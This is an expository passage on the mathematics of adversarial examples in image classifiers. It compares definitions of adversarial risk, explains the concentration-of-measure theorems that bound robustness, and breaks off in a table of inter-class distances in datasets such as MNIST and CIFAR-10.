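# Can adversarial examples be proven unavoidable?

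## What would it mean to prove that adversarial examples always exist?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning system mislabels it. In the usual case, from image recognition, a neural network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but mislabels it after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for anyone to see. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, lists passport control and the interpretation of medical scans among the affected applications.

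Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce that label. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One small network for reading handwritten digits misclassified only 1.64% of its test images, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors.

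Researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples, and later attacks broke them. This led Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, to ask whether any defence could work. Researchers have since proved many theorems in response, though not all of them address the same question. The unqualified claim that adversarial examples always exist is false, but several similar, more careful claims are true.

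### Classifiers, budgets and risk

A classifier is a function h that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to every input. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point x in an n-dimensional cube, and h divides that cube into regions, one for each label. The true label c(x) is the label h should assign to x. In a theorem, c is a given function, but in practice people have to judge what the true label is.

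The adversary may replace x by any x′ within a distance ε, the perturbation budget. Most work uses one of two distances. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The same ℓ∞ budget allows a larger ℓ2 distance as images grow. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets the adversary change every pixel by 3% of its range. This gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.84 on a digit image of 784 pixels and 11.6 on a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values, though the change is no easier to see.

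Standard risk is the probability that h mislabels an input drawn at random from the data. Robust risk is the probability that such an input is either mislabeled or has an adversarial example within the budget. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if its robust risk at budget ε is at most δ. A proof that no robust classifier exists therefore has to specify both ε and δ.

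### Three definitions of an adversarial example

That still leaves open what x′ has to do to count as an adversarial example. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, report that the field has no agreed answer, and that loose definitions have led to incorrect proofs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the candidates by what each one compares with the new label h(x′):

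- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label differs from the one it gave the original.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label differs from the true label of the altered input itself.

A toy case separates them. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is "high" from 0.5 upwards and "low" below that. The adversary may move an input by 0.05. Three classifiers then have these shares of vulnerable inputs:

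| Classifier | Wrong with no attack | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts at 0.5 (perfect) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cuts at 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Always "low" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

The cut at 0.6 mislabels every input from 0.5 to 0.6. The prediction-change definition covers inputs within 0.05 of the cut, from 0.55 to 0.65. The corrupted-instance definition covers inputs from 0.5 to 0.65. The error-region definition covers inputs from 0.45 to 0.65, because the classifier is right between 0.45 and 0.5 but the adversary can push those inputs into the mislabeled range.

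An input is vulnerable in the corrupted-instance sense exactly when the classifier already gets it wrong or it is vulnerable in the prediction-change sense, meaning that a nearby point gets a different prediction. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) uses this split into an error region and a "margin area". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues as a result about prediction change, although Shafahi and colleagues' definition compares the new label with the true class of x. Given this relation, the mismatch is harmless, because the theorem covers inputs that are either misclassified or close to a change of label, and these are the inputs vulnerable in the corrupted-instance sense.

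Other differences between the definitions do matter. The perfect classifier in the table is vulnerable on a tenth of its inputs by two of the definitions. Chowdhury and Urner give a starker example, in which all the data lie on two points that have different true labels and are closer together than the budget. The perfect classifier then has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, while a classifier that ignores its input has a risk of 1/2. This is surely better explained by a budget that is too large for the problem than by a fragile classifier, since the adversary is allowed to turn a real member of one class into a real member of the other.

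The same fault can be harder to see in high dimensions. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, and the true label depends on whether the coordinates average more than one half. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the exactly correct classifier has a robust risk of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For d = 3,072, the size of a small colour image, and ε = 0.03, that is at least 91%. The average of so many random numbers almost always falls within 0.03 of one half, so shifting every coordinate by 0.03 can move it to the other side. But the true label changes at the same point, so the classifier is still correct and its error-region risk is zero.

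For reasons like these, Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues agree in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), using the example of parity, the rule that labels a string of bits by whether certain of them add up to an odd number. Flipping a single relevant bit always changes the correct answer, so the correct rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that once the budget covers the whole input space, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the correct rule has the lowest error-region risk.

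The error-region definition has drawbacks too. Measuring the risk requires true labels for altered inputs that nobody has labelled. The definition also rules out a theorem that every classifier has adversarial examples, because a classifier equal to c has no error region. Such a theorem can hold at most for every imperfect classifier.

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the definitions agree. The classifier must be right on the original inputs, and changes within the budget must preserve the true label, a condition they call "truth proximity". Both conditions approximately hold when the network is accurate and the changes are invisible to people. Some papers include the second condition in the definition. For example, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) requires that the altered input keep its true label.

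However, truth proximity can fail on real images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on networks trained to withstand bounded changes to handwritten digits. The attack changes which digit a person sees, but the network keeps its old label. It reduced the true accuracy of some defended networks to the level of random guessing. A network can therefore look robust by the prediction-change test because its prediction stays the same even when the correct label changes.

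The gap can also be very wide. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that take a random string of bits and answer 1 if every bit on some list is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rule lists five bits and the learned rule lists those five and 95 more. The learned rule is wrong on about 3% of inputs. Changing its answer takes about fifty flips on average, so it looks very robust when measured by prediction change. Yet six flips are always enough to produce an error. At most five flips set the shared bits to 1, which makes the true answer 1, and at most one more ensures that one of the other 95 bits is 0, which makes the learned rule answer 0.

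### Some inputs or most, one classifier or all

With a definition fixed, "always" can still mean several things.

| What the claim ranges over | Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Some input has an adversarial example | Most inputs do |
| Classifiers | One classifier, or one type | Every classifier |
| Data | One distribution, or one family | Every distribution |
| Budget | A fixed fraction of the input's size | A fraction that shrinks towards zero as dimension grows |

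The claim that combines the strongest option from every row is false, so nobody can prove it. If two classes lie more than 2ε apart, labelling each input by the nearer class gives a robust risk of zero. Every theorem therefore proves a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues tabulate twelve results. Six of them allow an arbitrary classifier, and all six assume a random distribution for the inputs under attack. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which is typical, holds for any classifier on the cube and for most inputs of some class, provided that the classifier assigns that class no more than half the cube and that the data are not too dense anywhere.

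In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) use the error-region definition, so they have to assume that the classifier already makes some errors. Other claims fall between "every classifier" and "some classifier". The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, limits the claim to most networks of one type.

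The budget row is easy to misread because the same budget can be small in one distance and large in another. In the ℓ2 distance, the n-dimensional unit cube has a diameter of √n, so a constant budget becomes a smaller fraction of the diameter as n grows. Shafahi and colleagues use a budget of 10 as an example. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the diameter is about 388, so that budget is less than 3% of it. In the ℓ∞ distance, the diameter is 1 in every dimension, so a constant budget stays the same fraction. A guarantee that sounds strong in ℓ2 may therefore be weak in ℓ∞, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge about their own basic bound.

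All three definitions require only that a suitable x′ exist, even if no attacker could find it in a lifetime of computing. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) compares this with encryption, where people rely on ciphers that use a short key for long messages even though an adversary with unlimited computing power could break any of them. For the same reason, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) counts robust classification as impossible only when a fast algorithm can find the damaging changes.

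### The cases that prove too little

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is a counterexample to the claim that every classifier has adversarial examples. Its prediction never changes, so by the prediction-change definition it is perfectly robust at any perturbation budget. It is also useless, since with ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times in ten. A useful impossibility theorem must therefore exclude it, either by counting its ordinary errors against it or by requiring some accuracy.

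If a continuous path joins any two points in the input space, every non-constant classifier gives different labels to some pair of inputs within the perturbation budget ε of each other. A path between two inputs with different labels can be divided into steps shorter than ε, and the label must change across at least one of them. Stored images take only finitely many pixel values, but a similar argument applies because any image can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time. Every non-constant image classifier therefore gives different labels to some pair of images that differ by a single level in a single pixel.

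A classifier that labels one image a cat and another a truck must change its label somewhere between them, which proves that adversarial examples, in the prediction-change sense, always exist for some inputs. This should not worry anyone, because the path between the two images may run entirely through meaningless blends that no camera will ever produce. The argument matters only if the boundary has to pass near real data. Gourdeau and colleagues give the condition for this. If balls of radius ε around every possible data point overlap to form one connected region, no classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of zero unless all the data share one true label, because some point would lie in two balls whose centers have different true labels and would need both labels at once.

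Even if adversarial examples always exist, the chance that a random input lies near one might be one in a billion. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so a theorem that explains their finding has to show that *typical* inputs lie near an error or a change of label. Bastounis and colleagues define inevitability this way, requiring the claim to hold for a typical input with high probability.

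### Four kinds of result

Theorems about typical inputs can still differ in the cause they give for vulnerability. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The published theorems fall into a slightly different set of four categories.

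Some proofs show that no robust classifier exists for a given kind of data and a given perturbation budget. Only these proofs establish that adversarial examples are fully unavoidable, since no better network or training method could help. They depend entirely on their assumptions about the data. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that images satisfy these assumptions, because people seem to classify images robustly with few errors.

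In other proofs, a robust classifier exists, but no learner can find it because doing so would take too many examples or too much computing time. For an engineer, the outcome may be much the same as if none existed. But a learner with extra information, or one working on a problem with more structure, could still find one.

A third group of results concerns the networks people use and how they train them. Bastounis and colleagues describe one in which every accurate network of a certain depth and width is unstable on some well-separated set of data, while a larger network is both accurate and stable. Avoiding the instability therefore requires building a different network.

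Finally, a classifier might be robust even if nobody can prove that it is. Gourdeau and colleagues note that when inputs are lists of fractions, a program can check a classifier against the true labels throughout a ball by trying the points one after another. The program will stop if it finds an error, but it may run forever if there is none. This limits verification but leaves open whether any adversarial example exists. Arguments that borrow from Gödel's incompleteness theorem start from limits of this sort, so they need a further step to show that no classifier is robust.

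## Why can high-dimensional geometry defeat every classifier?

In many high-dimensional distributions, any set that holds even 1% of the probability lies a short distance from almost every point. If a classifier's errors form such a set, a small change can turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong, however it was designed or trained. The theorems that prove no classifier can be robust on certain kinds of data rely on this fact.

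### From a small error set to almost every input

Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ(A) be the probability that a random input falls in A. The expansion A_ε contains every point within distance ε of A. Under the error-region definition, these are the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or that have an adversarial example within distance ε, so the robust risk is μ(A_ε). Nobody knows the shape of A for a real network. A bound that covers every classifier must hold for every shape, so it depends on the shape whose probability grows most slowly as ε increases.

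Isoperimetry is the part of geometry that deals with this question. In ordinary space, a ball has the least surface for its volume. Adding a thin layer to a body increases its volume by roughly its surface area times the thickness of the layer, so a ball also grows most slowly. Now suppose that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent bell-curve number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slowest-growing set is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Shafahi and colleagues credit this result to Sudakov and Tsirelson, who published it in 1974. As a formula, it is

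μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The right-hand side is what a half-space would give. Its boundary starts at Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) and moves outwards by ε.

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, the boundary starts at Φ⁻¹(0.01), which is −2.33. Expanding the error set by 2.33 moves the boundary to 0, so the expanded set covers at least half of all inputs. Expanding it by 4.65 moves the boundary to +2.33, so it covers at least 99%.

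These distances stay the same as the dimension grows, but typical inputs get longer. With one coordinate, a change of 4.65 moves an input from one tail of the bell curve to the other. With n coordinates, a typical input has length about √n, because each squared coordinate averages 1. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a Gaussian input of that dimension has a length of about 388. A change of 4.65 is 1.2% of that length and, if spread evenly, shifts each coordinate by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

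The length of a high-dimensional input comes from many small contributions in different directions. The standard deviation along any single direction is still only 1, so a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the inputs is at most 2.33 from the centre.

Making fewer errors helps, but very slowly:

| Error rate | Expansion that covers half of inputs | Expansion that covers 99% | The latter as a share of length 388 |
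|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.42 | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 2.1% |

A classifier would need an error rate of about 10⁻³²⁹ for half of the inputs to be more than 10% of their own length away from the nearest misclassified point. That rate is too small to distinguish from zero in any test.

Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. It means that almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not negligibly small. Despite the name, the data need not bunch together in one place.

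### Errors on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument on data simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

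They then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, which cannot change the true label. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors, though this does not prove there were none.

Their theorem explains the short distance. Among error sets of a given size on a sphere, the one furthest from other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so with n = 500, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts only 0.10 above the equator. In general, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on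 the inner sphere. At an error rate of one in ten million, this is about 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far from the best possible at that accuracy.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs and measured them repeatedly during training. The distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate at the time. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed the same relationship between error rate and distance as a much simpler one. On this dataset, then, changing the design does not help unless it reduces the error rate.

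But the error rate can be reduced to zero. A classifier that measures the length of the input and compares it with 1.15 is always right, and no change smaller than 0.15 alters its answer. One of the three designs, which squares its hidden values, can learn such a rule. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. It reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. With one million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out for a random point, but an adversary can move the point in a direction where they do not.

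*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports another way to get a near-perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so typical distances differ between the spheres. The sphere theorem covers only classifiers that make some errors, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are wrong to describe it as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

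Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the sphere bound as a warning, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

### From the sphere to all concentrated data

The sphere and the Gaussian have exact isoperimetric inequalities, but most distributions do not. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument works without one, using the concentration function α(ε). This is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after it is expanded by ε, if the set originally held at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows.

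Their theorem has two steps:

1. If the error rate is greater than α(ε₁), more than half of the inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Suppose this were false, and let S be the set of inputs further than ε₁ from every error. S then holds at least half of the probability, so expanding it by ε₁ leaves out at most α(ε₁). That is less than the error rate, so the expanded set must contain an error. Some point of S is then within ε₁ of an error, which contradicts the definition of S.
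2. The errors expanded by ε₁ now hold more than half of the probability. Expanding them by a further ε₂ leaves out at most α(ε₂).

With a total budget of ε₁ + ε₂, the robust risk is therefore at least 1 − α(ε₂). The proof uses the error-region definition and works for any classifier and any true labelling. The constants are worse than an exact inequality would give, but the proof covers far more distributions.

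Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces where α(ε) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂ε²n) for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. If typical distances stay near 1 as n grows, a constant error rate leaves almost all inputs within a distance of order 1/√n of an error. Even if the error rate shrinks as n grows, the distance an adversary needs to move an input still goes to zero, unless the error rate shrinks exponentially fast.

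Spheres, Gaussians and evenly filled cubes are all normal Lévy families. So are random permutations, and so is any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates the adversary changes. For n independent coordinates, the constants are explicit, and at most exp(−b²/n)/μ(A) of the probability lies more than b changes away from a set A. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 150,528 independent features, changing about 1,180 features (less than 1% of them) is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. This holds whatever the features are and however each is distributed, but they must be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

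Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, starts from the cost of moving probability around. Let P be the distribution of inputs in one class, and let Q be any other distribution. The transport distance W(Q, P) is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability must move to turn P into Q. The theorem requires that, for every Q,

W(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2·KL(Q‖P)),

where KL is relative entropy, a measure of how much Q differs from P, and σ is a number that acts as the natural noise level of the class.

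Let Q be the part of the class that the classifier mislabels, and let e be the share of the class in that part. Then KL(Q‖P) is log(1/e), so the whole class can be moved into the error set over an average distance of at most σ√(2·log(1/e)). The mean distance from an input to the nearest error cannot exceed that bound, which is 3.03σ at an error rate of 1%.

The inequality also bounds r, the share of the class that is safe, meaning further than ε from every error. Moving the safe inputs onto the error set takes a distance of more than ε. But the total distance from the safe part to P and then from P to the error set is at most σ√(2·log(1/r)) + σ√(2·log(1/e)), so r ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)) once ε exceeds ε* = σ√(2·log(1/e)).

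For the standard Gaussian, where σ = 1, this method needs a budget of 6.07 to reach 99% of inputs from a 1% error rate, while the exact inequality needs only 4.65. But its one proof covers many kinds of data. A sphere of radius r satisfies the condition with σ close to r/√n, which gives the bound of Gilmer and colleagues. The uniform distribution on the cube also satisfies it, as does any distribution that a smooth function produces from Gaussian noise.

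Dohmatob's corollary for the ℓ∞ distance is too strong. It states that in n-dimensional flat space, every imperfect classifier fails when the adversary changes each feature by about σ√(2·log(1/e)/n). For a counterexample, suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33. Its error rate is 1%, and half of the inputs need a change of at least 2.33 in the first coordinate to become errors, however many other coordinates there are. The corollary would be right if the errors lay in a diagonal direction, where small changes to every coordinate add up, but it is stated for every classifier, regardless of where the errors lie. The main theorem, which uses straight-line distance or distance along a curved surface, does not have this problem.

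### What happens when the classifier makes no errors

All of these proofs begin by expanding a set of errors. If there are no errors, the set stays empty however far it is expanded, so the bounds give no information. In Dohmatob's formula, for example, log(1/e) becomes infinite.

Any theorem that uses the error-region definition has to exclude perfect classifiers. Dohmatob's theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition but also excludes them, because its proof requires the mislabelled part of the class to have positive probability.

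A perfect classifier has no misclassified inputs, so a theorem that covers it has to expand a different set. The obvious candidate is the set of inputs that get a different label, which exists for every classifier that uses more than one label. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove such a theorem for the prediction-change definition. If no label covers more than 99% of the inputs, one can divide the labels into two groups that both have non-negligible probability. In a concentrated space, expanding either group covers nearly everything, so nearly every input is close to an input in the other group, which has a different label. In a normal Lévy family, a perturbation of order 1/√n is enough to change the prediction on 99% of inputs.

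The proof applies to any way of dividing up the inputs, including the true labelling. If the data are concentrated and the true classes are not too unequal, most inputs lie close to an input with a different *true* label. A perfect classifier changes its answer between the two because the right answer changes, as in the earlier example of a cube whose label depends on the average coordinate. The "adversarial examples" that theorems of this type guarantee may therefore be correctly labelled.

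### Data from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) looked for an assumption closer to real images. They assumed that a function called a generator turns a list of d Gaussian random numbers into each image, as several image-generating networks did at the time. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest version means it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the random numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t.

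The proof moves the problem back to the Gaussian numbers. Each label corresponds to a region of pictures, and so to a region of lists that generate those pictures. The Gaussian inequality shows that most lists are a short distance from a list with a different label. Smoothness then guarantees that the two pictures are close as well. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share whose label can change within a distance η is at least

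1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, the bound is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their average length is at least √(d − 1). If d is large and L is much smaller than √d, a change of 2L is small compared with that length.

Classifiers with more labels are more vulnerable. Suppose all labels are equally common and the adversary can move the Gaussian numbers by a distance of 1. The general form of the theorem then implies that the adversary can change the label of at least 68% of pictures when there are two labels, 89% when there are ten and 98% when there are a thousand. The percentage rises because a label with a smaller share of the pictures has a smaller fraction of its region far from the boundary.

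An adversarial example here is an altered picture that changes the classifier's prediction and that the generator can produce. An adversary who may use any picture can do at least as well, but a classifier can limit the advantage. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it first replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. If the original classifier withstands changes up to size r among generated pictures, the modified one withstands arbitrary changes up to size r/2. The greatest robustness that classifiers can achieve against arbitrary changes is therefore at least half the greatest they can achieve against changes that stay among generated pictures.

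They also prove that the same change can fool different classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, and no label covers much of the space. Then the guaranteed probability that a single change alters both predictions is only 2δ lower than the guaranteed probability for one classifier.

The theorem cannot explain most of the fragility that Fawzi and colleagues measured. They trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and estimated its smoothness. They concluded that any classifier can be made to change its label on a quarter of the pictures by altering each one by at most 10% of its length. The most robust network they tested failed at 0.2%, and undefended networks failed at about 0.02%. The bound therefore allows classifiers at least fifty times more robust than these.

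The theorem also applies to human vision. If people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many Gaussian inputs. Fawzi and colleagues accept this implication and suggest that good models of natural images need a low dimension or some abrupt changes. They also note that their bound concerns the size of a change, not whether a person would notice it.

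### The unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generator and worked directly with the cube of all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem assumes a limit on how densely each class is packed. Let U be the highest density a given class reaches at any point, where data spread evenly over the whole cube would have density 1 everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the classifier assigns this class's label to at most half of the cube's volume, which is true of at least one label whenever there are two or more.

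The proof then runs as follows:

1. The part of the cube with other labels has a volume of at least 1/2.
2. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a standard Gaussian point into a point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so two points in the cube are at most 0.40 times as far apart as the Gaussian points they came from. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much as expanding the matching Gaussian set by √(2π)·ε, about 2.5ε.
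3. By the Gaussian inequality, the volume further than ε from any other label is at most Φ(−√(2π)·ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. An input of the class is safe only if it lies in that remaining volume. Because the density is at most U, the probability of this is at most U times the volume.

A random member of the class is therefore misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

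1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published statement of the theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out the error and give the version above, which the original appendix proves.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, a tiny distance for a photograph-sized input, the bound is 99.3%. But U = 1 means that the class fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns the class's label to only half the cube misclassifies half of the class. If the class lies entirely inside that half, U is at least 2, and the bound is 98.6%.

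The proof doesn't use the error rate. It expands the set of points with other labels, which fills at least half the cube even for a perfect classifier, so the theorem avoids the limitation of the error-region results. But the earlier caution still applies. Suppose two classes are each spread evenly over 1% of the cube. By the inequality in step 2, more than 99% of either class lies within an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 of the other class. An invisible 3% change to every pixel moves an image by 11.6, so if real classes filled that much of the cube, an imperceptible change could turn genuine members of one class into genuine members of another.

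The bound is much weaker for the ℓ∞ distance. A change with ℓ2 length 0.03 alters no pixel by more than 0.03, so the theorem still applies to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, but it ignores the changes of much greater ℓ2 length that are possible within that budget when many pixels change together. Shafahi and colleagues show that no general argument can use these larger changes to improve the bound much, because some sets grow hardly any faster in the ℓ∞ distance than the bound requires. One example is the half of the cube where the first pixel is darker than mid-grey, since an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves its boundary by only ε.

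A tighter version of the bound still guarantees some vulnerability when there are many labels. If a thousand classes each fill a thousandth of the cube evenly, and the classifier divides the cube accordingly, at least 23% of a class is vulnerable at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and at least 58% at 0.1.

A separate theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers adversaries who may change a few values by any amount. If the adversary can alter k of the n values, the probability is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For a photograph-sized input and a class with U = 2, changing about 950 of the 150,528 values is enough to reach 99%.

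### Forcing a particular wrong label

So far, the adversary has only had to change the label to any other one. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants a specific label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The region with that label may be far smaller than half the cube, so step 1 of the cube proof no longer holds.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument by first using part of the budget to enlarge the target region. Let V be a lower bound on the volume of every label's region. In the cube, α(ε) is at most exp(−πε²), so expanding any such region by a distance just over √(ln(1/V)/π) makes it fill more than half of the volume. The reasoning is the same as in the first step of the proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues. Allowing a further distance ε then puts all but at most U·exp(−πε²) of the source class within reach of the target.

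The extra perturbation an adversary needs to choose which wrong label the classifier outputs depends on V but not on the dimension. It is about 1.5 if the target label occupies a thousandth of the cube. When the budget for an ordinary attack is a fixed fraction of the cube's diameter, that budget grows with the dimension, and the extra becomes negligible by comparison.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that they know of no earlier result of this kind for targeted attacks, but the 2018 appendix by Mahloujifar and colleagues contains a closely related theorem. If a label has probability greater than α(ε₁), then a budget of ε₁ + ε₂ can force that label on all but α(ε₂) of the inputs. This theorem measures the target region by its probability under the data, so it requires the data to be concentrated, whereas the newer result measures the region by volume and requires only a limit on the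 density of the source class.

### Where the proofs use the spread of the data

Each of these proofs needs the data to be spread out in some way, but the assumption enters at different points.

| Theorem | Set that expands | Required spread | Definition | Covers a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Errors on the inner sphere | Even over the sphere | Error on the same sphere, so the true label is unchanged | No |
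| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main theorem | All errors | α falls quickly | Error region | No |
| Dohmatob | Mislabelled part of one class | Transport inequality with small σ | Corrupted instance | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Inputs with other predicted labels | Smooth function of many Gaussian numbers | Prediction change | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Volume with other labels | Peak density U not too high | Corrupted instance | Yes |

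In the first four theorems, the isoperimetric or concentration inequality applies to the data's own distribution, or to the Gaussian numbers used to generate it. If the inequality doesn't hold for the data, the proof fails. The cube theorem instead uses an inequality about plain volume, which is always concentrated in the cube. The data enter only at the last step, when the proof multiplies the safe volume by U, so the result depends on how large U is.

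In high dimensions, U can become enormous even when a class covers almost the full brightness range of every pixel. For photograph-sized inputs and a budget of 10, the bound gives no guarantee once U passes about 10¹³⁸. A class reaches that density if it evenly fills a smaller cube in which each pixel uses about 99.8% of the brightness range, because its density is 1 divided by the cube's volume. In 150,528 dimensions, a cube with side 0.998 has a volume of less than 10⁻¹³⁰, and a side of about 0.9979 reduces the volume to about 10⁻¹³⁸.

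Data like these are hardly less spread out than before. If several classes shared the smaller cube, stretching it to full size and applying the theorem there would recover nearly the original guarantee, provided the classifier gave the class no more than half of the smaller cube. A very large U therefore makes the bound useless without making the data safe. Safety also requires the classes to be far enough apart for a boundary to pass between them, which the peak density of a single class doesn't measure.

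## Do real images meet the conditions of these theorems?

Adversarial examples can be avoided when any two inputs with different true labels are more than 2ε apart. In that case, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class has zero robust risk.

To prove this, let x be an input of class A, and let x′ be any point within ε of x. The distance from x′ to class A is at most ε. Any member of another class is more than 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from x′. Class A is therefore the nearest class to x′, so the classifier labels x′ correctly.

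The argument works for any number of dimensions, any number of classes and any distance. The geometric theorems can therefore explain the fragility of image classifiers only if real images meet their conditions.

### The gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove the same result for classes at least 2r apart, using a classifier whose scores change slowly. Each class's score is the input's distance from that class divided by r, so the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

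They also measured the gaps in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs of animals in nine groups). For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance.

| Collection | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap between test and training images |
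|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

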